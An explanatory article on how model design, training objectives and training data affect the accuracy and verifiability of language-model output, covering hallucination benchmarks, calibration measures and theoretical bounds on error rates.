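# How model design affects the accuracy and verifiability of AI outputs, and the methods proposed to improve them

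## What accuracy and verifiability mean for a model's output

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. People use these models to look up facts, summarise documents and draft work that others will rely on, so the accuracy and verifiability of the output matter. Accuracy is how often the output is true, and verifiability is whether a reader can check that it is. Both depend heavily on decisions developers make when building a model, from which texts they train it on to how they score its answers. The best-known failure is hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or that its cited source does not support.

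### How developers build a model

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. Given some tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. The choice usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. Developers fix it before training, and it affects how a model stores a fact and whether the model produces that fact when a user asks for it.

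Training starts with pretraining, in which a model with random initial weights predicts the next token at each point in an enormous body of text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The developers choose both the texts and the prediction target, which does not depend on whether a sentence is true. Suppose someone later asks how many million British thermal units of heat a short ton of coal coke gives off. The answer is 24.8. If that figure appeared many times in the training text, the weights may well store it. If it appeared once or never, the model still assigns a probability to every possible number, and it will output one of them unless later training has taught it to decline.

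Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but not especially good at answering a question. All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. A person, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The examples and scores largely determine what the model does when the coke figure is missing from its weights. For example, a scoring rule that gives no points for "I don't know" favours guessing.

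Developers also choose whether a model relies only on its parametric knowledge, which is the information it can produce from its weights alone, or also uses retrieval, which fetches documents at answer time and places them in the model's input. They can also train the model to cite those documents.

### Five properties of an answer

An answer is true if it matches the world, and the true answer to many questions changes over time. India overtook China as the most populous country in 2023, so a test with an older answer key will mark the correct answer wrong.

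An answer is faithful if it accurately reflects the source the model was given. Suppose a user supplies an engineering table that misprints a value for coke as 28.4 instead of 24.8. A faithful summary repeats the incorrect 28.4. A model that outputs 24.8 from its weights gives the correct value for coke but misreports the table.

Models can misrepresent a source even when they can judge it correctly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and found that models made open questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established. The models recognised most of these overstatements when Zyskind had them check the full texts separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. When Zyskind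 assembled a fixed answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the cited papers, that figure rose to 95 percent. Testing a model's judgement is therefore a poor way to predict the accuracy of its ordinary answers.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Scale AI, a company that keeps a leaderboard for a set of 2,500 very hard questions, gives the plain version: average confidence of 50 percent should go with 50 percent accuracy. Matching averages are not quite enough, though. A model could put 90 percent on half its answers and 10 percent on the rest, be right half the time in both groups, and pass. The usual remedy is to sort answers into groups by stated confidence, compare confidence with accuracy inside each group, and combine the gaps into a single error:

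calibration error = √( Σ (share of answers in the group) × (accuracy − confidence)² )

A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reader tell which answers to doubt. For example, a model that is right on 59 percent of questions and reports 59 percent confidence in every answer has no calibration error.

Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", instead of guessing. It requires an estimate of the chance of being right and a rule for when that chance is too low. A model with a good estimate may still answer when the chance is too low, because post-training favoured answering. It may also decline a question it would have got right, which deprives the user of a correct answer.

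An answer is checkable if a reader can establish, with reasonable effort, whether it is true. A citation helps if the source exists and contains the claim, and so does a calculation with its steps laid out. In 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, the chatbots were usually right. But on 4 August Google's Gemini said that 12,210 people had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. With neither a citation nor a calculation to check, Full Fact's staff had to work out where the number came from. Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals of July, so its figure wrongly included the arrivals of 1 August. A link to the official half-year statistic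 would have let the staff check the answer directly. The main objection from Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, concerned calibration, as the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both accuracy and verifiability under the term "information integrity". Its 2024 generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI, defines the term broadly as the range of information in a society and the ways people create, exchange and consume it. According to the profile, high-integrity information separates fact from fiction, opinion and inference, and makes clear its uncertainties and how much it has been vetted. Readers can trace it to its original sources with appropriate evidence. It is also accurate and reliable, can be verified and authenticated, has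 a clear chain of custody, and gives a reasonable idea of when it may stop being valid.

Truth corresponds to NIST's "accurate", and calibration to the acknowledgement of uncertainties. The link to original sources covers faithfulness and checkability together, since a source that does not bear the claim out is no evidence for it. The expiry date is a refinement of truth, and one that the chatbots in Full Fact's test plainly lacked: DeepSeek still had Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, weeks after Andy Burnham had taken over. Abstention has no clear counterpart, perhaps because NIST describes information and an abstention withholds it. That is a real gap when one applies the definition to a model, which has to produce something whether or not it has the information. (NIST treats hallucination under a separate heading, as "confabulation".)

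### Counting right answers, wrong answers and silence

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that guesses wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to separate the two, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. The models get no documents or search tool, so the test covers only the knowledge stored in their parameters. They are instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

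A grading model then puts each response into one of four classes. The coal coke question comes from this test: "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested decimal, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the exact value is uncertain without a reference table counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of responses in the four classes, in that order, the measures are:

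accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 69 percent does not mean that 69 percent of all its answers are false. It means that the model gave a wrong answer to 69 percent of the questions it failed to get right, and a partial answer or none to the rest.

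The measures can rank models differently. On 1 November 2026, the results page for the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score. The remaining values are calculated from the formulas, and those marked ≈ are not published figures.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
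|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 10% | ≈ 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈ 59% | ≈ 4.6% | ≈ 37% | 11% | 54 |

The figure for Fable's wrong answers is 68 minus 46. Carbon's comes from solving two equations: wrong answers are 11 percent of everything that is not correct, and correct answers exceed wrong ones by 54 points.

Someone who has just received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, 22 of Fable's 90 answers were wrong, or about one in four, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon (calculated here). Fable answered more questions correctly on this test, but its answers are less reliable. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and Carbon leads by eight points on that measure. Fable is preferable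 only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right one does good. That might be true for someone who checks every answer anyway, but is unlikely to be true for a pharmacist.

A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee usefulness either. The lowest on the page, 4 percent, belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, which is not among the top three by net score. Its net score can therefore be 46 at most, and it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in November 2025. The best net score then was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 39 percent accuracy and an 81 percent hallucination rate. The rise in the best net score from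 4.8 to 54 in a year probably understates the progress, since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

AA-Omniscience does not measure two of the five properties, faithfulness to documents and whether a reader can check an answer against a source, because it provides no documents. It measures calibration only indirectly, through the model's decision to answer or not.

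### Being right every time

The published AA-Omniscience scores also come from a single pass through the questions. One pass is enough to estimate an average over thousands of questions, and Jackson and colleagues found almost no change in the net score when they repeated the test ten times on some models. But a user cannot learn from one pass whether a model will answer the same question correctly tomorrow. Full Fact's test asked chatbots when England last won a major football trophy. On some days several of them correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022.

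*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of lapse on elementary tasks. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on 24 November 2026. It has 544 text and image prompts, grouped into families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across the variants and repeated runs. The top five of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, and in every family they produced a right answer within four tries. Their strictest scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

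If a model answers 97 questions in 100 correctly and its errors fall at random, it will get four in a row right about 89 percent of the time and twenty in a row about 54 percent. A workflow that needs twenty correct answers in a row will therefore fail nearly half the time.

These figures are not error rates for everyday questions, however. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam tests known weaknesses. Visual perception was involved in 73 percent of the wrong answers, and models presumably do better on text alone. Google's launch post, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, also reports that models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months.

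### How long a finding stays true

Change at this speed is a problem for readers of the research literature, much of which describes models that few people would now choose. Queen and Zou (2026) tried to measure the problem in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the set-up behind each of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect, scaled so that 1 means as strong as in the original paper and 0 means gone. They counted a finding as "expired" if its trend was at one fifth or less by September 2026.

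By that rule 22 of the 50 findings (44 percent) had expired and 17 (34 percent) had weakened, while 8 (16 percent) persisted and 3 (6 percent) had grown stronger. The expired ones are mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, losing a fact in the middle of a long document, or inventing references. Hallucination in niche subjects is among the effects that weakened without disappearing. One of the three that grew is the preference of models for their own output when they act as judges, which matters for every method that has one model grade another. (It should matter less where the grader only compares a short answer with a reference, as in AA-Omniscience.)

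A hallucination rate measured in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a model released in 2026, so an older result needs its date and, where possible, a newer measurement. In the retest, "expired" describes the fitted trend, and Queen and Zou note that the effect can remain strong in individual models. The retest is a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarizes *Nature*'s coverage. In the same article, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, cautions that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, and not always the newest ones.

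## Why predicting the next word produces false statements

During pretraining, nothing tells a model which sentences are true. The objective is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text:

cross-entropy = average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training texts *x*

Here *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the text *x*, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so each token adds its own penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.7 for a token the model gave a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

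Suppose the next training sentence gives the birthday of someone the model has never encountered. The best available prediction spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 5.9. A more cautious model might put 90 percent on "an unknown date" and spread the other 10 percent over the calendar. Its loss would be 8.2, since the sentence does contain a date, and training would push it towards the even spread. But when a user later asks for such a birthday, a model with the even spread will give a date that is wrong 364 times in 365. Training to minimise cross-entropy favours text that is plausible in context, and without evidence about the person, every date is equally plausible.

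### Judging whether a text is valid

This example does not prove that models must err. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never produce a falsehood, and neither would a model that perfectly matched the distribution of a training text containing none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper largely from OpenAI, showed why one should still expect errors from a base model trained on a large but finite body of flawless text. It compares generating text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

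All plausible texts fall into a set *V* of valid texts or a set *E* of errors, which contain |*V*| and |*E*| texts. The training text follows a distribution *p*, which gives no probability to errors. The model's distribution is *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to *E*.

The "is it valid?" test consists half of texts drawn from *p* and half of errors picked at random, each error being equally likely. Any language model can take this test. One computes the probability *p̂*(*x*) and counts the text as valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. The share of the test that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem connects the two error rates:

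err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives these texts and their share of the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with the two ways the classifier can go wrong. The first is accepting an error. The errors share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates accepted errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test.

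The classifier may also reject a valid text. Valid texts appear in the test half as often as in the training text, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of training text that lies below the threshold. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold differs from this share by at most δ. Very little of that probability can belong to valid texts, since there are |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must belong to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

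For a question about someone's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and an abstention. (When a model answers prompts, |*V*|/|*E*| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.) If the classifier misjudges 10 percent of the test and δ is zero, then:

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.195

At least 19.5 percent of the model's replies will be false. The bound is far higher for people the model has no information about. If the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, all the dates fall below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies every valid example, which is half the test. The bound is then 99.5 percent, and the true error rate is 99.7 percent.

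A classifier can also fail because it uses the wrong kind of model. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. To continue either "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has trained on. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting mistakes in the same category.

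### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is hard to apply directly because nobody knows err_iiv for a real model and a real body of text. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could use to infer one from the others, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with a quantity one can count, the singleton rate (sr). This is the number of facts that appear in exactly one training example, divided by the total number of examples, *N*. Examples that only abstain do not count as stating a fact.

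The idea goes back to Alan Turing's estimate of the "missing mass", the probability that the next item drawn from a source has not appeared before. He estimated it as the share of items so far that appeared exactly once. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 examples that each give someone's birthday, 200 of them about people who appear nowhere else in the set. An example picked at random then has a 20 percent chance of being about someone the other 999 do not mention. A new example from the same source should therefore have about a 20 percent chance of being about someone not in the training set.

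For these unknown people, training has provided no information about the date. One may as well imagine that someone draws their birthdays at random after training has finished. The classifier then does no better than a coin toss on them, so err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of two in the theorem turns this back into the whole of it. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the result is:

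err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should give false answers on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. This is approximate, and it needs a lot of data. The third term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of only 8 percent. For a billion examples the term is half a point and the guarantee is about 19 percent.

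The proof holds even if a model gets every singleton right. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every date in the training data, including those it has seen once, and guesses only about people it has not seen. Its error rate is still about equal to the singleton rate. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the training data altogether. A real model that stores one-off facts imperfectly could have a higher error rate.

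When every fact appears many times in the training data, the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound does not imply any errors. The capitals of countries are an example, and base models rarely get them wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by two of the same authors, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved an earlier form of the result. It gives a lower bound on the rate of false statements, equal to the singleton rate (there called the monofact rate) minus miscalibration, but it doesn't cover prompts or abstentions. Leaving out abstentions was a serious gap, since abstaining is the obvious way to avoid a false answer.

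### Calibration, and how post-training can escape the bound

The bound is worthless if δ is large enough, so the argument also depends on pretraining keeping δ small. For example, the texts above the threshold might have 70 percent of the model's probability but make up only 60 percent of the training distribution. If we multiply the probability of each of these texts by a factor *s* and rescale everything so that the total is still 1, the slope of the cross-entropy at *s* = 1 is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which is δ. Because the slope is positive, making *s* slightly smaller lowers the cross-entropy, so training can keep improving the model in this way until δ reaches zero. This holds for any model flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment, which large neural networks presumably are.

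A model can have a small δ without having learned much. For example, a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. This measure is also narrower than calibration in the usual sense, because it compares only two totals at a single threshold.

Post-training has other objectives, so nothing keeps δ small afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched much less well after reinforcement learning. This evidence is old and comes from a single model, though it fits the theory.

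A model that post-training has taught to answer "I don't know" to every question about a birthday has an error rate of zero. The theorem still applies, but the training text gives dates and hardly ever contains the model's one high-probability reply, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model that abstains more often than abstentions occur in the training text therefore loses calibration as δ measures it, but its stated confidence need not become less accurate. For example, a model that declines to name a date because its chance of being right is 1 in 365 has assessed its chances correctly.

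In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The rest of the *Nature* paper, including an experiment on scoring rules, concerns why it usually doesn't. Some models released in 2026 do decline to answer many questions, as Gemini 4 Carbon did on AA-Omniscience.

### How well the explanation holds up

Some of the idealised assumptions probably make the bound too low. Real training text contains falsehoods, which models can repeat. The proof also allows only one way to state each fact, though there are usually several. Kalai and colleagues assume that users' questions have the same distribution as those in the training data, and they expect more errors when the distributions differ. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about famous people should get fewer errors.

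The assumption that facts are arbitrary limits the result much more. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, since nothing else about a person reveals the date. But a model can often infer a person's native language from their name and birthplace without having seen it stated. For such facts, the singleton rate would overstate how often the model has to guess.

Few references should be singletons, because other pages and papers usually mention a publication several times, yet invented references were long among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent them because they store titles less reliably than a database would. In Queen and Zou's retest, invented references had declined more than hallucinations in niche subjects, as would be expected if better models can fix this fault.

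*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), a follow-up study cited in the *Nature* paper, tested the singleton bound directly. Miao and Kearns built sets of 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts repeated and trained thousands of very simple models, which predict each item from the one before. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 percent, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

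The direction is as predicted, but the slope is only half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest. Miscalibration accounts for the difference, because it grew along with the singleton rate in these models and the bound subtracts it. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact coefficients varied a good deal with the type of model and the data, so they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. They saw the same positive relationship when they fine-tuned language models on biographies. Both experiments used data that they had constructed to have a known singleton rate, which is much easier than measuring one in a real pretraining corpus. (The published version lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.)

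But missing facts cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give false answers even when they have the facts they need. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists and a final detail that rules out one of them. The model had to name the right scientist without a search tool. They also asked the model about the decisive facts in two separate questions.

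Error rates ranged from 2.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, was wrong 24 percent of the time, and in 61 percent of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across the eight configurations, the share of errors that followed two correct answers ranged from 36 to 80 percent. When Hu and colleagues put the profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst erred 3.4 percent of the time.

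These errors are consistent with the general theorem, which applies whatever the reason a model cannot separate valid texts from errors. But they fall outside the singleton bound, since the models had evidently stored the facts. Hu and colleagues attribute them to associations that are frequent in the training text and override the detail that matters. In their example, a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because that is the usual advice for short distances in the training text, even though the user needs to bring the car.

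The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the errors. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not measure which associations were frequent in it. They checked whether models tend to choose famous names, but error rates were lower when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They suspect that associations between particular people and particular awards or institutions cause the errors. The ranking of the models is also uncertain because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

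### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the theory of computation to reach the stronger conclusion that every language model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate on something. It treats both the model and the truth as computable functions, meaning procedures that a computer can carry out, and counts any disagreement between the two as a hallucination. The conclusion follows because no model can learn every computable function.

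Results of this kind typically rest on a diagonal argument. The proof starts with a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to each question to be different from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model, however good, is therefore wrong on the question that shares its number.

The argument shows that there is at least one question a model would answer wrongly, but not that wrong answers are common or that anyone will ever ask that question. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that some hallucination is inevitable but deny that this explains the problems people have with language models in practice.

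The argument is also a poor basis for choosing remedies. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, argues from it that models cannot fully correct themselves and therefore need outside help such as retrieval. But a model combined with a fixed database is also a computable system, so the same argument applies to the combination. Retrieval may still be useful for other reasons.

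In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but under Xu and colleagues' definition it would hallucinate on almost every question, since "I don't know" is not the correct answer. The two results are therefore compatible, and the dispute is mostly about whether an abstention counts as a hallucination. Calling it one would be odd, because an abstention does not mislead anyone about the fact in question.

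The reply leaves open how useful a model without hallucinations could be. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database avoids errors by leaving out nearly all valid output. Abstaining only when necessary is much harder, because it requires a reliable sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. In Hu and colleagues' test, a model's correct answers to the separate questions would have been a misleading sign.

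### Changing the objective

If cross-entropy ties a base model to its training text, developers could change the objective during pretraining rather than leave the correction to post-training. The simplest change is to give some examples more weight. After training their film-fact models, Miao and Kearns counted a small subset of the examples a second time. This made the models overconfident about those facts, so miscalibration increased while the singleton rate stayed the same. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the examples reduced false statements by up to 40 percent without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested.

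This result confirms that miscalibration can reduce hallucination, as the bound allows. It is less clear that miscalibration would make a general-purpose model more useful. The models shift probability towards facts they have learned well, so they are more likely to produce one of those facts when they generate freely. But when a user asks who directed a particular obscure film, putting more probability on facts about other films does not supply the director's name.

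Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that cross-entropy lets common facts crowd out rare ones, and they try to make the model learn the rare ones better. If the training text mentions the red shoes of brand A a thousand times as often as the blue shoes of brand B, a model can get a low cross-entropy by associating shoes with red, whatever the brand. It then gives the wrong colour for brand B, even though the right one was in its training text.

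Some of their measurements support this. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known subjects, the base model Qwen3-8B ranked the correct answer first for 16 percent of the questions. The correct answer was among its most probable candidates for 37 percent. In more than half of those cases, then, the model ranked a false answer above the correct one.

PretrainRL starts from a base model and a list of known facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and the correct object. For each fact, the software gives the model the subject and the relation and collects the most probable completions. It discards the correct one and keeps the others as examples of what the model should not output. Training then minimises a combination of two losses:

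total loss = preference loss + λ × cross-entropy

The preference loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a method normally used in post-training. It falls when the probability of the correct answer rises relative to that of a false one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The number λ sets the weight of ordinary next-token training on the correct statement. Liu and colleagues include this training because the preference loss compares only two answers. When the correct answer starts with a very low probability, the loss tends to reduce the false answer's probability without increasing that of the correct one.

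The table gives the percentage of PopQA questions that three small base models answered correctly.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 13.1 | 16.3 | 23.7 |
| Further next-token training only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 13.4 |
| Preference loss only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| PretrainRL (both) | 37.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |

Used alone, the preference loss made all three models less accurate on this test, while further next-token training helped the two Qwen models but hurt Llama. Combining the two gave every model its highest accuracy. The combination also did best on a second set of facts, from Wikidata. There it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 24 to 48 percent, while next-token training alone raised it to 31 percent.

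Even so, the best of these models failed on half of the PopQA questions. Liu and colleagues measure whether a model answers correctly, but not whether it declines when it has no correct answer. They regard training a model to say "I don't know" as concealing the problem, which is fair for facts that were in the training text. The method is also closer to standard practice than its name suggests, because they apply it to finished base models instead of pretraining a model with the new objective. It needs the correct answer to every fact it trains on, so it can raise the number of facts a model learns but does not help with birthdays that are missing from the data, for which the model still has to guess or abstain.

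## How the choice of training data affects accuracy

Developers choose which documents a model trains on, how often it trains on each one, and whether the text indicates where it came from. These choices affect which facts the model can later state correctly. In the extreme case, a fact such as a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Most facts that people ask about do appear, but they may appear in ten documents or ten thousand. Some of the documents are wrong, and none is newer than the day the developers stopped collecting.

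### How often a fact appears

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2022) measured how accuracy on a question depends on the number of training documents that could have taught the model the answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, software counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of trivia questions that had ten such documents and more than 55 percent of those that had ten thousand.

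The count of matching documents is a crude measure, because only a third of the 300 that Kandpal and colleagues sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question. People given the background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every matching document for a sample of questions, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents, but barely changed on those that had few, since the model had already failed most of them.

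Training on more text of the same kind would not improve accuracy on rare facts much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections of training text and found that they largely covered the same facts. The number of documents about each fact was closely correlated across the collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. They also estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people's accuracy on rare facts.

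Models have improved a great deal since then, but the dependence on frequency remains. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. A checking service compared the references with public catalogues, and another model judged whether they were relevant. The two results together give a quality score between 0 and 1. For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was:

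quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the coefficients) and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.46 on a topic with 100,000 works and 0.18 on a topic with 100. Increasing the number of works on a topic tenfold improves the score about as much as doubling the size of the model.

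The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation in the scores, which leaves much to other factors, such as how the developers selected and cleaned the text. The study is correlational, and *S* is a stand-in for training data that Smith and colleagues could not inspect. One of them co-founded the checking service, but the service agreed with human reviewers on 94 percent of ratings and never accepted a reference that the reviewers judged fabricated.

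The largest model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times the size of DeepSeek's model, while the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both estimates are extrapolations far beyond the models in the fit. The prompt was also strict, demanding ten references and nothing else, so a model that could recall four real ones could not stop at four.

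A very small model with almost nothing to draw on may repeat the same reference. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B produced were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

The imbalance also exists between cultures. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of models that respond to Arabic prompts with ravioli and whiskey where a local food or drink would fit.

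### Stored but hard to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether rare facts get into a model's weights, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it correctly without seeing any of that passage.

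The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it answered immediately. Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page views and compared the top and bottom fifths.

| | Stored | Known, of those stored |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from popular pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Facts from little-read pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

On these figures, the model both stores and recalls about 60 percent of the rarer facts. Storing them as reliably as the popular ones would raise that to about 63 percent, while recalling them as reliably would raise it to about 80 percent, so recall is the larger problem for this model. Letting the model produce intermediate text before its answer, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, raised recall of the stored rare facts by 20 points.

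This makes Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters look too pessimistic, although the two tests used different questions. But a little-read Wikipedia page is not very rare by the standards of training text, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia and other sites copy it. A fact that appears only once, on a page that nobody copied, may well be missing from the weights.

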